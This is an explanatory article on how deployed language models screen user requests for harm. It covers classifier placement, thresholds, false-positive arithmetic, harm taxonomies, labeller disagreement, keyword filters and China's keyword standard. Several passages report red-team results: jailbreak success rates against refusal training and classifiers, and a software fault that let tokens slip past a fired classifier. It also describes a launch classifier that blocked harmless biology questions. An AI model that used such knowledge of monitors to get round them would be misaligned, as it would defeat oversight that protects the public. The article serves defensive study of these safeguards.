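# How deployed language models screen user requests for harm

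## What a harm screen is and how its errors are counted

Most people use language models for ordinary work, but some ask for help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore check what users ask and what the models answer. A harm screen is any automated check, separate from the main model's own judgment, that decides whether a request or an answer may be harmful. It applies a policy, the company's written rules on what people may do with the model. A flag is a screen's finding that a text may break the policy.

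Screens range from lists of forbidden words to language models that reason through each case. OpenAI and Anthropic rely mostly on classifiers, models that sort text into categories or score it for harm. Every screen misses some harmful requests, which can give dangerous help to people who will misuse it, and raises some false alarms, which deny help to people with a good reason to ask.

### The path of a request

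Suppose a pharmacology student uploads a lecture handout and asks Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, which parts of snake venom lower blood pressure. Classifiers check the request before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, content from connected services and stored memory. A sentence in the handout could therefore cause a block even though the student never typed it. If they flag nothing, the model starts its answer, but the classifiers can still stop it partway. Anthropic's apps usually send a flagged request to a less capable Claude model, a step the company calls fallback. The classifiers flag requests broadly in some subjects, including toxicology, so the student may well get the weaker model's answer.

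A check on the request can stop a harmful exchange before any harmful text is generated, and it avoids running the main model. But it can't examine the answer, and some innocent-looking requests lead to harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of an image generator that turns a benign prompt into an inappropriate picture, which only a check on the output can catch.

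Companies differ in when they check the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that scores the answer after every token (a word or a piece of one). Each score estimates from the text so far whether the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops generating as soon as a score passes a set limit. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for developers, checks a streamed answer in chunks of 200 tokens by default. A larger chunk either delays the answer or lets more of it reach the user unchecked, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026). A check on the finished answer can use the full text, but the user must wait for the result or may read the answer before the check is done. OpenAI's most careful classifier is slow, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*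 (OpenAI, 2025), and in some circumstances the company runs it in the background and steps in afterwards if it detects unsafe content.

A screen's results also depend on the software around the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, one attack seemed completely successful until Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier fired.

Some answers look harmless on their own but are harmful when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, identified this as a weakness of judging requests and answers separately. Their replacement scores the request first and then, as the model writes, scores each new batch of tokens together with the request. Testers tried to get past both designs and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.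 The researchers counted an attack as a serious breach if it drew substantial answers to more than five of the eight. The separate checks had 13 such breaches in 695,000 queries and the joint check had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The joint check's rate is based on only two breaches, and the designs guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that the difference in models mattered much. The joint check also cost about 50% more to run.

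All of these checks run while the user waits, but review can also happen afterward. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes offline monitors that perform better than the real-time classifiers because they can use more time and computing power, but cannot intervene right away.

Later review can also connect separate requests. A single request for a short political post or a correction to a few lines of code may give no cause for concern, but a thousand of them from one account may add up to an influence campaign or an intrusion. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual conversations and then analyses the summaries together, as described in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI similarly says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and that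 its existing checks for customers who allow no data storage judge each interaction individually.

To connect requests, a company normally has to store them. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, Anthropic keeps requests and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers whose data it previously did not store. Many of these customers objected. Anthropic has since announced, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a version that lets customers keep the records in storage they control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without retaining the data. The system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

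### Refusal training and content moderation

Companies also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, adjusting its parameters to make refusal more likely. A screen leaves those parameters unchanged and produces a separate verdict. OpenAI uses both and calls the combination defense in depth. In a 2026 update on its Astra model, OpenAI listed training to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests alongside additional protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop activity in progress.

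The main reason for a second layer is that training fails against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts that testers had used to try to extract weapons information. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training and about 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier on the request cut the success rate to 2%, and classifiers on both request and answer cut it to 0.5%. The difference between 16% and 14% probably understates the effect of refusal training. The researchers suspect that testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, which would explain why even the model without refusal training produced so few harmful answers.

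A second test used machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, after the researchers discarded those that failed against a model without refusal training. Of the rest, 86% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded when the model also had classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both tests used only jailbreaks, so they don't measure how often refusal training stops a harmful request that someone makes plainly.

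Screens are also easier to change than the model they protect. When Anthropic found that Fable 5 was turning away too many biology questions, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier within weeks. One model can also have different screens for different users. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

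Harm screening resembles social media moderation, and the two share some tools. OpenAI offers its gpt-oss-safeguard classifier to both chatbot developers and forums, and one of its examples is a video-game forum that wants to sort posts about cheating. But a social network judges posts that users have published or want to publish. Other people can report these posts, and the network can remove them, label them or show them to fewer people. An exchange with a language model is usually private, so there are no other readers to report it, and the harm often lies in what the user could do with the answer. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for some of its tests covers both situations, separating messages that ask for help with harm from messages that themselves contain harmful content. Moderators deal mostly with harmful content, while a screen on a language model must also catch polite,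 technical questions that would pass unnoticed on a forum.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a flag on a harmless text, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful text that no screen flags. A clear false positive occurred at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the system switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" Anthropic soon fixed that case. Blocking or downgrading harmless requests is called over-blocking.

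Other cases are harder to count because whether a decision is an error depends on the policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on material outside its intended scope. In biology, that scope includes dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose development began with toxic components of snake venom. If the screen sends a researcher working on such a drug to the weaker model, it is working as intended, so this is not a false positive even if the project is legitimate. A company's error rate therefore depends partly on how it defines its harm categories.

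Most classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score at or above which the screen flags a text. Once people have labelled a set of texts as harmful or harmless, four measures describe how the screen did:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the screen flags | True flags ÷ all harmful items |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that the screen flags | False flags ÷ all harmless items |
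| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | True flags ÷ all flags |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |

Some tests report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a screen that flags everything or almost nothing cannot have a good F1.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts and more harmless ones with them. Suppose that a classifier scores 100 requests, of which 10 are harmful. With invented numbers, three thresholds might give:

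| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 10) | Harmless flagged (of 90) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 1.1% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 4.4% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 13 | 90% | 14.4% | 41% | 0.56 |

F1 is highest at 0.7, but the formula doesn't account for how serious a miss or a false alarm is. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses to let more harmless requests through, while a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms. By that reasoning, a company worried about biological weapons might well choose the bottom row.

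The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first gave to testers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. They had designed it and set its thresholds for robustness. A later version covering the same weapons topics refused about 1.74%. The thresholds explain only part of that drop, since the researchers had also written a much fuller description of harmless content and improved the training data. For the chemical-weapons version, they tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the request and one for the answer. They chose the pair with the highest recall on jailbreaks among those that kept the increase in the whole system's false positives below fixed limits. The limit was half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

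The limits apply to the whole system because each screen adds its own false flags. A screen that scores an answer at every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false flag, and one is enough to end the answer, so it makes sense to count errors per exchange. A company can set a low threshold on a first check that uses little compute if a flag there only sends the exchange to a more accurate second check.

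Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier, which Anthropic tried to build for biology. It launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely benign. The retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and Anthropic checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. However, the 85% figure doesn't separate false flags from correct ones, and the drop is an improvement only to the extent that the eliminated flags were false.

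### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are a small share of all requests, which changes what an error rate means. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 harmless, and its screen has a recall of 95%.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 50 |
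| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 66% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, ten of every eleven flags fall on harmless requests like the pharmacology student's, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Better recall barely helps, since a screen that caught all 1,000 harmful requests at the same false positive rate would still have a precision of only about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of twenty would raise precision much more.

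A small increase in the false positive rate can add substantially to the work of people who review flags. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives an example from email screening in which a 1% false positive rate sends analysts 500 legitimate messages a day. If the true rate is 1.5%, they get 750. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items would hardly show the difference between these rates.

Rates this low are achievable on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of them. That figure includes correct flags, so the false positive rate can hardly have been higher. It doesn't show precision, the share of flags that were correct. An average can also hide that some users face more errors than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals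 by 0.38 percentage points across Claude.ai traffic, and by more on questions about chemistry.

Public test sets contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than the example above. In ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts to a chatbot, about 7% are toxic. In XSTest, which researchers wrote by hand, 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. A screen with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99% on XSTest's mix and 88% on ToxicChat's, against 9% in the example. The same screen's F1 would be 0.97 on XSTest's mix, 0.91 on ToxicChat's and 0.16 in the example. A high F1 on a public test is therefore weak evidence of how many flags would be right in daily use.

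The false positive rate depends on which harmless items the testers choose, but not on how many harmful items the test contains. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company makes a competing classifier, ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on two collections of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The model flagged 17.8% of one collection and 90.5% of the other.

This makes it hard to choose a threshold in advance, since harmless requests in service may differ from those in the test. *ConformalGuard* examines a statistical remedy called conformal prediction. The developer first scores a set of texts known to be harmless. For each new text, the method computes the share of texts, counting the new one, that score at least as high as it does. It flags the new text only if that share is at or below the target rate. With 999 harmless texts and a target of 1%, it flags a new text only if at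 most nine of them score at least as high. If new harmless texts come from the same mix as the old, the chance of a false flag is then no more than 1%, whatever classifier produced the scores. A target of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 harmless texts before the screen can flag anything. The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes, which is also what makes thresholds drift.

Recall is even harder to measure in deployment. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of flagged requests, but the misses are among the requests that the screen didn't flag. In the invented example with the 1% rate, there are 50 misses among 989,060 unflagged requests, or about one in 20,000, so a random sample of a few thousand would probably contain none. Companies instead use labelled test sets and pay testers to attack the system. Anthropic also uses its offline monitors to estimate how often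 harmful exchanges get past the real-time classifiers, and how often those classifiers stop harmless ones. But the monitors can miss harmful requests too, and any that both systems miss are not counted.

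## Deciding what counts as harmful

Someone must decide which texts are harmful before anyone can count misses or false alarms. Companies record that decision in several documents. A usage policy sets out what users may do with a model. A taxonomy lists the harm categories a classifier uses to sort texts. Labelling rules specify how the people or models that label example texts should treat particular cases, and classifiers learn from those examples. These documents are often inconsistent with one another, which causes many puzzling flags.

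### What users agree to and what classifiers look for

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibits academic dishonesty, real-money gambling, political campaigning and the use of OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. None of these has a category in the free moderation tool OpenAI offers developers, which sorts content under 13 headings such as hate, self-harm and violence. Some would be hard to add, because a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War, for example, reads the same whether the student wants to study the essay or hand it in.

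The moderation tool also flags things that users are free to write. One of its categories covers people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. OpenAI prohibits promoting self-harm, but admitting to it does not break that rule. Another category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, and in OpenAI's sample result, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

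Anthropic's *Usage Policy* similarly states that a block by the company's real-time safeguards does not by itself mean that the user has violated the policy. Some of Anthropic's rules depend on facts that no classifier can determine from a request. For example, users may look for weaknesses in a computer network only with the owner's authorization, but authorized and unauthorized requests could be worded identically. Anthropic may also agree on different restrictions with government customers, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions for particular uses.

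The labelling rules are the most detailed of the three documents, and companies publish them less often. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, a collection of rules that separates the content a classifier should catch from the content it should let through. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, has a public standard for judging chatbots' answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard, which defines 12 hazards and adds eight principles for edge cases. For most crimes, an answer may describe the crime but not enable, encourage or endorse it. Labellers must apply these definitions whatever their personal views. They judge only the answer and use the request as context, so the standard can't be applied unchanged to a screen that checks only the request.

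### Four lists of harms

Llama Guard is Meta's guard model, a language model fine-tuned to act as a safety classifier. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for it, 12 of which correspond to the MLCommons hazards. The other two are elections, which MLCommons treats as a kind of specialized advice, and abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs). One version of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model, which Artificial Analysis tested, has 23 categories. *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes 11 for Mistral's moderation service. The table groups the four companies' categories by subject.

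| Subject | OpenAI (13) | Meta (14) | NVIDIA (23) | Mistral (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and threats | Violence; graphic violence | Violent crimes | Violence; threat | Violence and threats |
| Weapons | Part of "illicit/violent" | Indiscriminate weapons | Guns and illegal weapons | No separate category |
| Other crime | Illicit; illicit/violent | Non-violent crimes | Criminal planning; regulated substances; fraud; malware; illegal activity | Criminal |
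| Self-harm | Self-harm; intent; instructions | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm |
| Sexual content | Sexual | Sexual content; sex crimes | Sexual | Sexual |
| Sexual content involving children | Sexual/minors | Child exploitation | Sexual (minor) | No separate category |
| Hate and harassment | Hate; harassment; a threatening form of each | Hate | Hate; harassment | Hate and discrimination |
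| Privacy | None | Privacy | Personal information | Personal information |
| Professional advice | None | Specialized advice | Unauthorized advice | Health; financial; law |
| Copyright and similar rights | None | Intellectual property | Copyright, trademark, plagiarism | None |
| Falsehoods | None | Defamation; elections | Politics, misinformation, conspiracy | None |
| Jailbreaking | None | None | None | Jailbreaking |
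| Profanity | None | None | Profanity | None |
| Remaining categories | None | Code interpreter abuse | Manipulation; high-risk government decisions; immoral or unethical; needs caution; other | Dangerous |

All four lists cover violence, crime, self-harm, sexual content and hate. Only NVIDIA has a category for profanity and only Mistral has one for jailbreaking. Professional advice appears on every list except OpenAI's. OpenAI's usage policy instead prohibits tools that give others tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI's classifier also lacks a privacy category, but the usage policy has a section on privacy.

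Categories with similar names can have different boundaries. OpenAI counts hateful content about chess players as harassment, because they are not a protected group. MLCommons accepts answers that demean people for their profession, and Mistral's hate category covers only protected characteristics. Meta's definition rules out all specialized medical advice, while MLCommons accepts it if the answer includes a disclaimer, and MLCommons labellers don't check whether the advice is correct. Meta's elections category covers only false statements, but the MLCommons standard treats even a correct election date as unacceptable if the answer has neither a disclaimer nor a link to an authoritative source.

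Whether a request counts as harmful can depend on the policy a developer chooses. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a person asks for guidance on using dietary supplements to lower cholesterol. The model labels the question unsafe under NVIDIA's default policy, but safe under a custom policy that allows general advice on health and diet. Developers can make similar changes in other systems by editing the category descriptions given to Llama Guard or by switching off a Mistral category. MLCommons also lets developers leave out specialized advice and sexual content where those hazards don't matter to their product.

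NVIDIA's list is long partly because annotators could go beyond its original categories. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) gave them 12 core categories and an "Other" label, where they could describe the harm in their own words. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. The 23 labels are those 21 categories plus "Other" and "Needs Caution", which is for ambiguous texts. The finer categories also slightly improved the classifier's safe-or-unsafe verdicts, raising its average F1 from 0.787 to 0.803.

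A general list can still leave out harms that matter to particular users. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between chatbots and people aged 13 to 21. The researchers began with 84 types of risk from earlier research and found seven more while labelling, including young people's overreliance on a chatbot to interpret their relationships. Many of the 91 types have no counterpart in the general taxonomies. When the researchers tested existing classifiers on their labels, F1 ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.73 for a model trained on NVIDIA's earlier data. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the classifiers do their own task badly, because nobody had trained them to look for many of these harms.

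A classifier may not detect every category on its list well. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI reports that its classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

### Severity levels and the middle label

If the only labels are safe and unsafe, every borderline text has to be given one or the other. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, added a middle label, "controversial", to its guard model. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines unsafe content as harmful in most scenarios, safe content as safe in most scenarios, and controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The model counts controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

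The team had few examples of controversial texts, so it used models to find more. It had noticed that a model's verdicts on borderline texts depended on the proportion of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. The team split its data in half and varied this proportion to train a strict model and a permissive one on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text as controversial when the pair's two verdicts conflicted.

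The Qwen Team calls its three labels severity levels, but the middle one, "controversial", shows that a text is near the boundary between safe and unsafe, not how much harm it could cause. A rude joke and an ambiguous question about a pathogen could both be labeled controversial, even though the question could lead to much greater harm. Similarly, OpenAI's scores express the classifier's confidence that a text belongs in a category, so a violence score of 0.9 doesn't mean worse violence than a score of 0.6.

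The mode can matter more than the model. On requests from an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it had 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. Because the model was the same, the reversal suggests that NVIDIA's annotators applied a broader idea of harm than ToxicChat's. The Qwen Team's headline average of 0.90 uses the better mode for each test, which a company can't do with live requests because they have no labels.

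NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous texts leaves the decision to the developer in much the same way. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) describes two versions of an NVIDIA guard model, a permissive one trained to treat these texts as safe and a defensive one trained to treat them as unsafe. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) classifies requests that combine text and images by the action to take (allow, warn, review or refuse) rather than by severity. This makes the labels more useful to a company, but they then depend on which actions the company can take, since a service with no human reviewers can't use "review".

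### Requests, depictions and harmless mentions

Many hard cases arise because harmful and harmless texts share a subject and much of their vocabulary. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its tests separates three situations:

- In a request, the user asks for help to carry out, plan or produce something harmful.
- In a depiction, the user's message itself contains or describes harmful content.
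- In a benign mention, the user raises a sensitive topic for a purpose such as education, news, fiction or prevention, without seeking to enable harm.

Under this policy, asking how to build a pipe bomb is a violation, but asking which terrorist attacks were the deadliest in history is not. The short definitions in some taxonomies separate these cases less clearly. Mistral's crime category covers content that "describes or promotes illegal activities", which, taken literally, would include a history of a famous bank robbery. In practice, the result depends on the labelled examples the classifier learned from. The MLCommons standard is clearer because it lets an answer describe most crimes. The exception is child sexual exploitation, where an answer may contain information about the subject but may not describe the abuse.

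Fiction makes the distinction between describing and encouraging harder to apply. Under the MLCommons rules, a chatbot may not encourage a user to rob a bank, but it may write a scene in which one robber urges another to go through with the plan. A separate rule forbids answers that go beyond common knowledge in helping someone commit a crime, even if the user shows no bad intent. Together, the rules allow the robber's speech but not a workable plan for opening a particular vault, even in a character's dialogue. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its ban on impersonation, but its ban on sexualizing minors applies even in fiction and roleplay. OpenAI's violence category has no exception for fiction, so the developer of a writing tool would probably have to ignore many of its flags.

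Questions about prevention can look even more like requests for harm. For example, Artificial Analysis's policy treats a parent's question about how to protect children from online predators as safe. A useful answer would explain how predators approach children, and a predator could read it too. The policy allows the question despite that risk, presumably because general warning signs help parents much more than they help predators.

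The balance is less clear for dual-use requests. MLCommons judges them by how specific and how accessible the information is. Labellers accept general information that is too indirect to act on, unless the user has shown malicious intent, and they generally give a chatbot as much leeway as a search engine. They reject an answer if it contains obscure or non-public material, or if it combines available facts into a plan of action. This test is sensible for a finished answer, but screening only the request means predicting how specific the answer will be.

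A user's intent may also become clear only over a whole conversation. For example, a user might ask for a polite email from a bank's security team, then a web page with a login form, and finally advice on sending the email to a thousand people. A bank employee could have good reasons for each request, but together they suggest a phishing campaign. Llama Guard can read the earlier messages as context, but it gives a verdict only on the last one. MLCommons tests one request and one answer at a time, and according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions.

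Labelling a whole conversation causes a different problem, because a screen must act on a particular message. In NVIDIA's dataset, annotators gave each exchange a single verdict. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues then applied that verdict to the user's request, reasoning that a request which draws out a harmful answer is itself unsafe. A request that seems innocent can therefore be labelled "unsafe" because of the model's answer. If the exchange was unsafe, a panel of three language models judged the answer separately, since it might have been a refusal.

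### How Anthropic redrew the line for biology

MLCommons tells labellers to assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous. Anthropic did the opposite for biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company places biology requests on a scale from clearly benign, through a safety margin and then dual-use requests, to clearly harmful. At launch, the classifier's boundary was so far toward the benign end that it flagged almost every biology request, and Opus 5 answered the flagged requests instead.

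Anthropic gave several reasons for this. According to its assessments, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Legitimate and dangerous work can also involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The company expects sophisticated attackers to exploit this by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It also cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

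The remaining reason was timing. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude classifier so that people in other fields could use it while the company refined the classifier. It knew this would frustrate biologists but judged that acceptable because misuse could be catastrophic. This is a good argument for blocking dual-use requests, where a mistake could have serious consequences, but for simple educational questions it mainly explains why Anthropic tolerated errors it couldn't yet avoid.

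Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing the permitted uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules. On August 7 it announced the retrained classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

The update mostly helps people with everyday questions. Fable 5 now interprets lab results, explains symptoms and teaches biology more often, and it gives healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and that some harmless requests within the safety margin would still be blocked.

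For those professionals, the company plans to judge the user as well as the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. A virologist and an anonymous user could then send the same question and get different treatment. This suits dual-use work better than any rewording of a category, because in such cases the classifier lacks information about the person asking.

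Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version of the classifier, the text of the constitution, or the number of remaining fallbacks that are false positives. Part of the 85% drop could therefore come from a more permissive boundary. Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the work it describes, but outsiders can't check how much protection, if any, the change removed.

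### How often labellers disagree

Even with written rules, people often disagree about the same text. In *Guarding with Judgment*, two annotators independently chose one of the four actions for each of 27,819 requests and answers, and agreed on 85.5% of them. A classifier that copied one annotator perfectly would have differed from the other on about one label in seven.

Only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements were between the two middle actions, "warn" and "review". In the other 3,514, or 87%, at least one annotator had chosen to allow or refuse outright. The middle options gave annotators a place to put difficult cases, but they still disagreed about which cases were difficult.

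Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues report agreement of about 74% among the 12 annotators who labelled NVIDIA's dataset. At least three annotators judged each text, and the majority decided whether it was labelled safe or unsafe. If the 74% is the average agreement between pairs of annotators on whether a text was safe, and each text had exactly three annotators, then about 39% of the texts had a split vote. The final labels would not show which texts these were, because a two-to-one vote for "unsafe" produces the same label as a unanimous one.

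Labellers seem to agree more when they work closely together. In Yu and colleagues' *YouthSafe* project, three researchers first labelled 15% of the real conversations separately and reached a reliability score of 0.84 on whether an exchange was risky. They used their disagreements to revise the definitions, then divided the remaining conversations among themselves. They had the advantage of applying definitions they wrote themselves. A large company has to pass its rules to many labellers who didn't write them, and increasingly to language models. The Qwen Team, for instance, had several of its own models vote on labels and checked the results against a small set labelled by people.

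These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the projects used different texts, labels and measures of agreement. People probably disagree less about ordinary requests than these figures suggest, since researchers deliberately collect sensitive and borderline texts, while most people ask chatbots about uncontroversial things. But the choice of where to draw the line between harmful and harmless matters for borderline texts, and on those texts a small difference between two classifiers' scores may reflect the labellers' habits more than the quality of either classifier.

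High agreement also doesn't make a label right for everyone. All 12 of NVIDIA's annotators lived in the United States, and Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues warn that the annotators' personal views and cultural backgrounds may have influenced how they judged ambiguous cases. NVIDIA's 2026 model uses the same taxonomy in 12 languages. Its human-written prompts were all in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate to produce the versions in other languages.

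No fixed taxonomy can settle these disagreements, because some are about values and others are about facts missing from the text. This is a good reason to let developers adjust categories and thresholds, as Meta, Mistral and NVIDIA do in different ways. But OpenAI and Mistral both plan to keep improving the models behind their moderation services, and they warn that developers may need to recalibrate their custom rules when the scores change.

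## Word lists, patterns and file matching

A word filter searches each request or answer for terms on a list of forbidden words and flags the text if it finds one. It produces no scores, so nobody has to recalibrate it. Word lists are among the oldest screening methods, and companies still use them where an exact match is enough to make the decision. They work badly as a general test for harm, because harm depends on what a sentence means.

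### How lists and patterns find text

Suppose a developer's list has 10,000 terms, including "bomb" and "kill". The software first converts the request to lower case so that "Bomb" matches "bomb". The Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, can then find all the terms in one pass through the text, whereas searching for them one at a time would take 10,000 passes. It stores the terms in a tree, where terms that begin alike, such as "bomb" and "bombard", share a path. The software reads the request character by character, follows the paths that match and reports each term it completes. The search time depends mostly on the length of the request, so even a very long list adds almost no delay or cost.

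A simple search for "kill" also finds "skill". In English, the developer can prevent this by requiring a space or punctuation mark on each side of the term. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so word boundaries are harder to find. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (Zhu and Bronk, 2011) tested search engines in China and found that the filters for pornographic terms also caught some innocent terms that used common characters.

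Some sensitive information has a recognisable form but no fixed wording. A regular expression is a pattern that describes such a form. This one finds 16-digit payment card numbers:

`(\d{4}[ -]?){3}\d{4}`

Here `\d{4}` stands for four digits and `[ -]?` for an optional space or hyphen. The `{3}` repeats that group three times, and four more digits complete the number.

The pattern also matches a 16-digit order number. A developer can remove most of these accidental matches with the Luhn check, a sum that card numbers must satisfy. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is divisible by 10. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers use to test payment software, gives 30. One in ten random numbers also passes, so the check removes about 90% of the accidental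 matches.

### Exact decisions without understanding

Rules are easy to inspect. The same text always gets the same verdict, and developers can use the log to see which entry caused it. If "fertilizer" causes 400 flags a day and nearly all of them are on gardeners' requests, the developer can delete that entry without affecting the rest of the list. Changes take effect as soon as the software loads the new version.

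Software that uses a word list flags a listed word regardless of what the user means by it. If "kill" is on the list, the software flags "How do I kill a program that has frozen my computer?" XSTest includes many harmless prompts with alarming words like "kill".

A word list can just as easily miss a harmful request. "Write a text that will convince an old woman I'm her grandson, so she sends me money" is clearly meant for fraud, but it contains only ordinary words, so the list doesn't flag it. The developer could add a rule that flags any request containing both "grandson" and "money". That rule would catch this request, but it would also flag a grandmother asking how much money to give her grandson for his graduation.

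Requiring two words together reduces false alarms because fewer harmless texts contain both, but a rule that looks for "make" and "bomb" still flags "How do I make a bath bomb?" Longer lists catch more harmful requests and more harmless ones, much as lowering a classifier's threshold does, though a classifier can also learn from the rest of the sentence.

### China's keyword requirement

Chinese regulators treat word lists as a standard part of screening. The current national standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Its main text requires providers to check what users enter with "keywords, classification models, and other means". Providers must also announce that they will take measures, such as suspending service, against users who repeatedly enter illegal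 or "unhealthy" content. An appendix sets out the size of the keyword library and of the question banks that providers need for testing:

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 17 risks, with 100 or 200 keywords for each | Weekly |
| Questions for testing generated content | 2,000 | 31 risks, with 20 or 50 questions for each | Monthly |
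| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 17 risks, with 20 questions for each | Monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, with 20 questions for each | Monthly |

Of the 17 risks that the keyword library must cover, eight come under "socialist core values", a heading that includes subversion, terrorism, obscenity and false information. The other nine are forms of discrimination. The minimums for each risk add up to 2,500 keywords, so providers can decide how to distribute the remaining 7,500.

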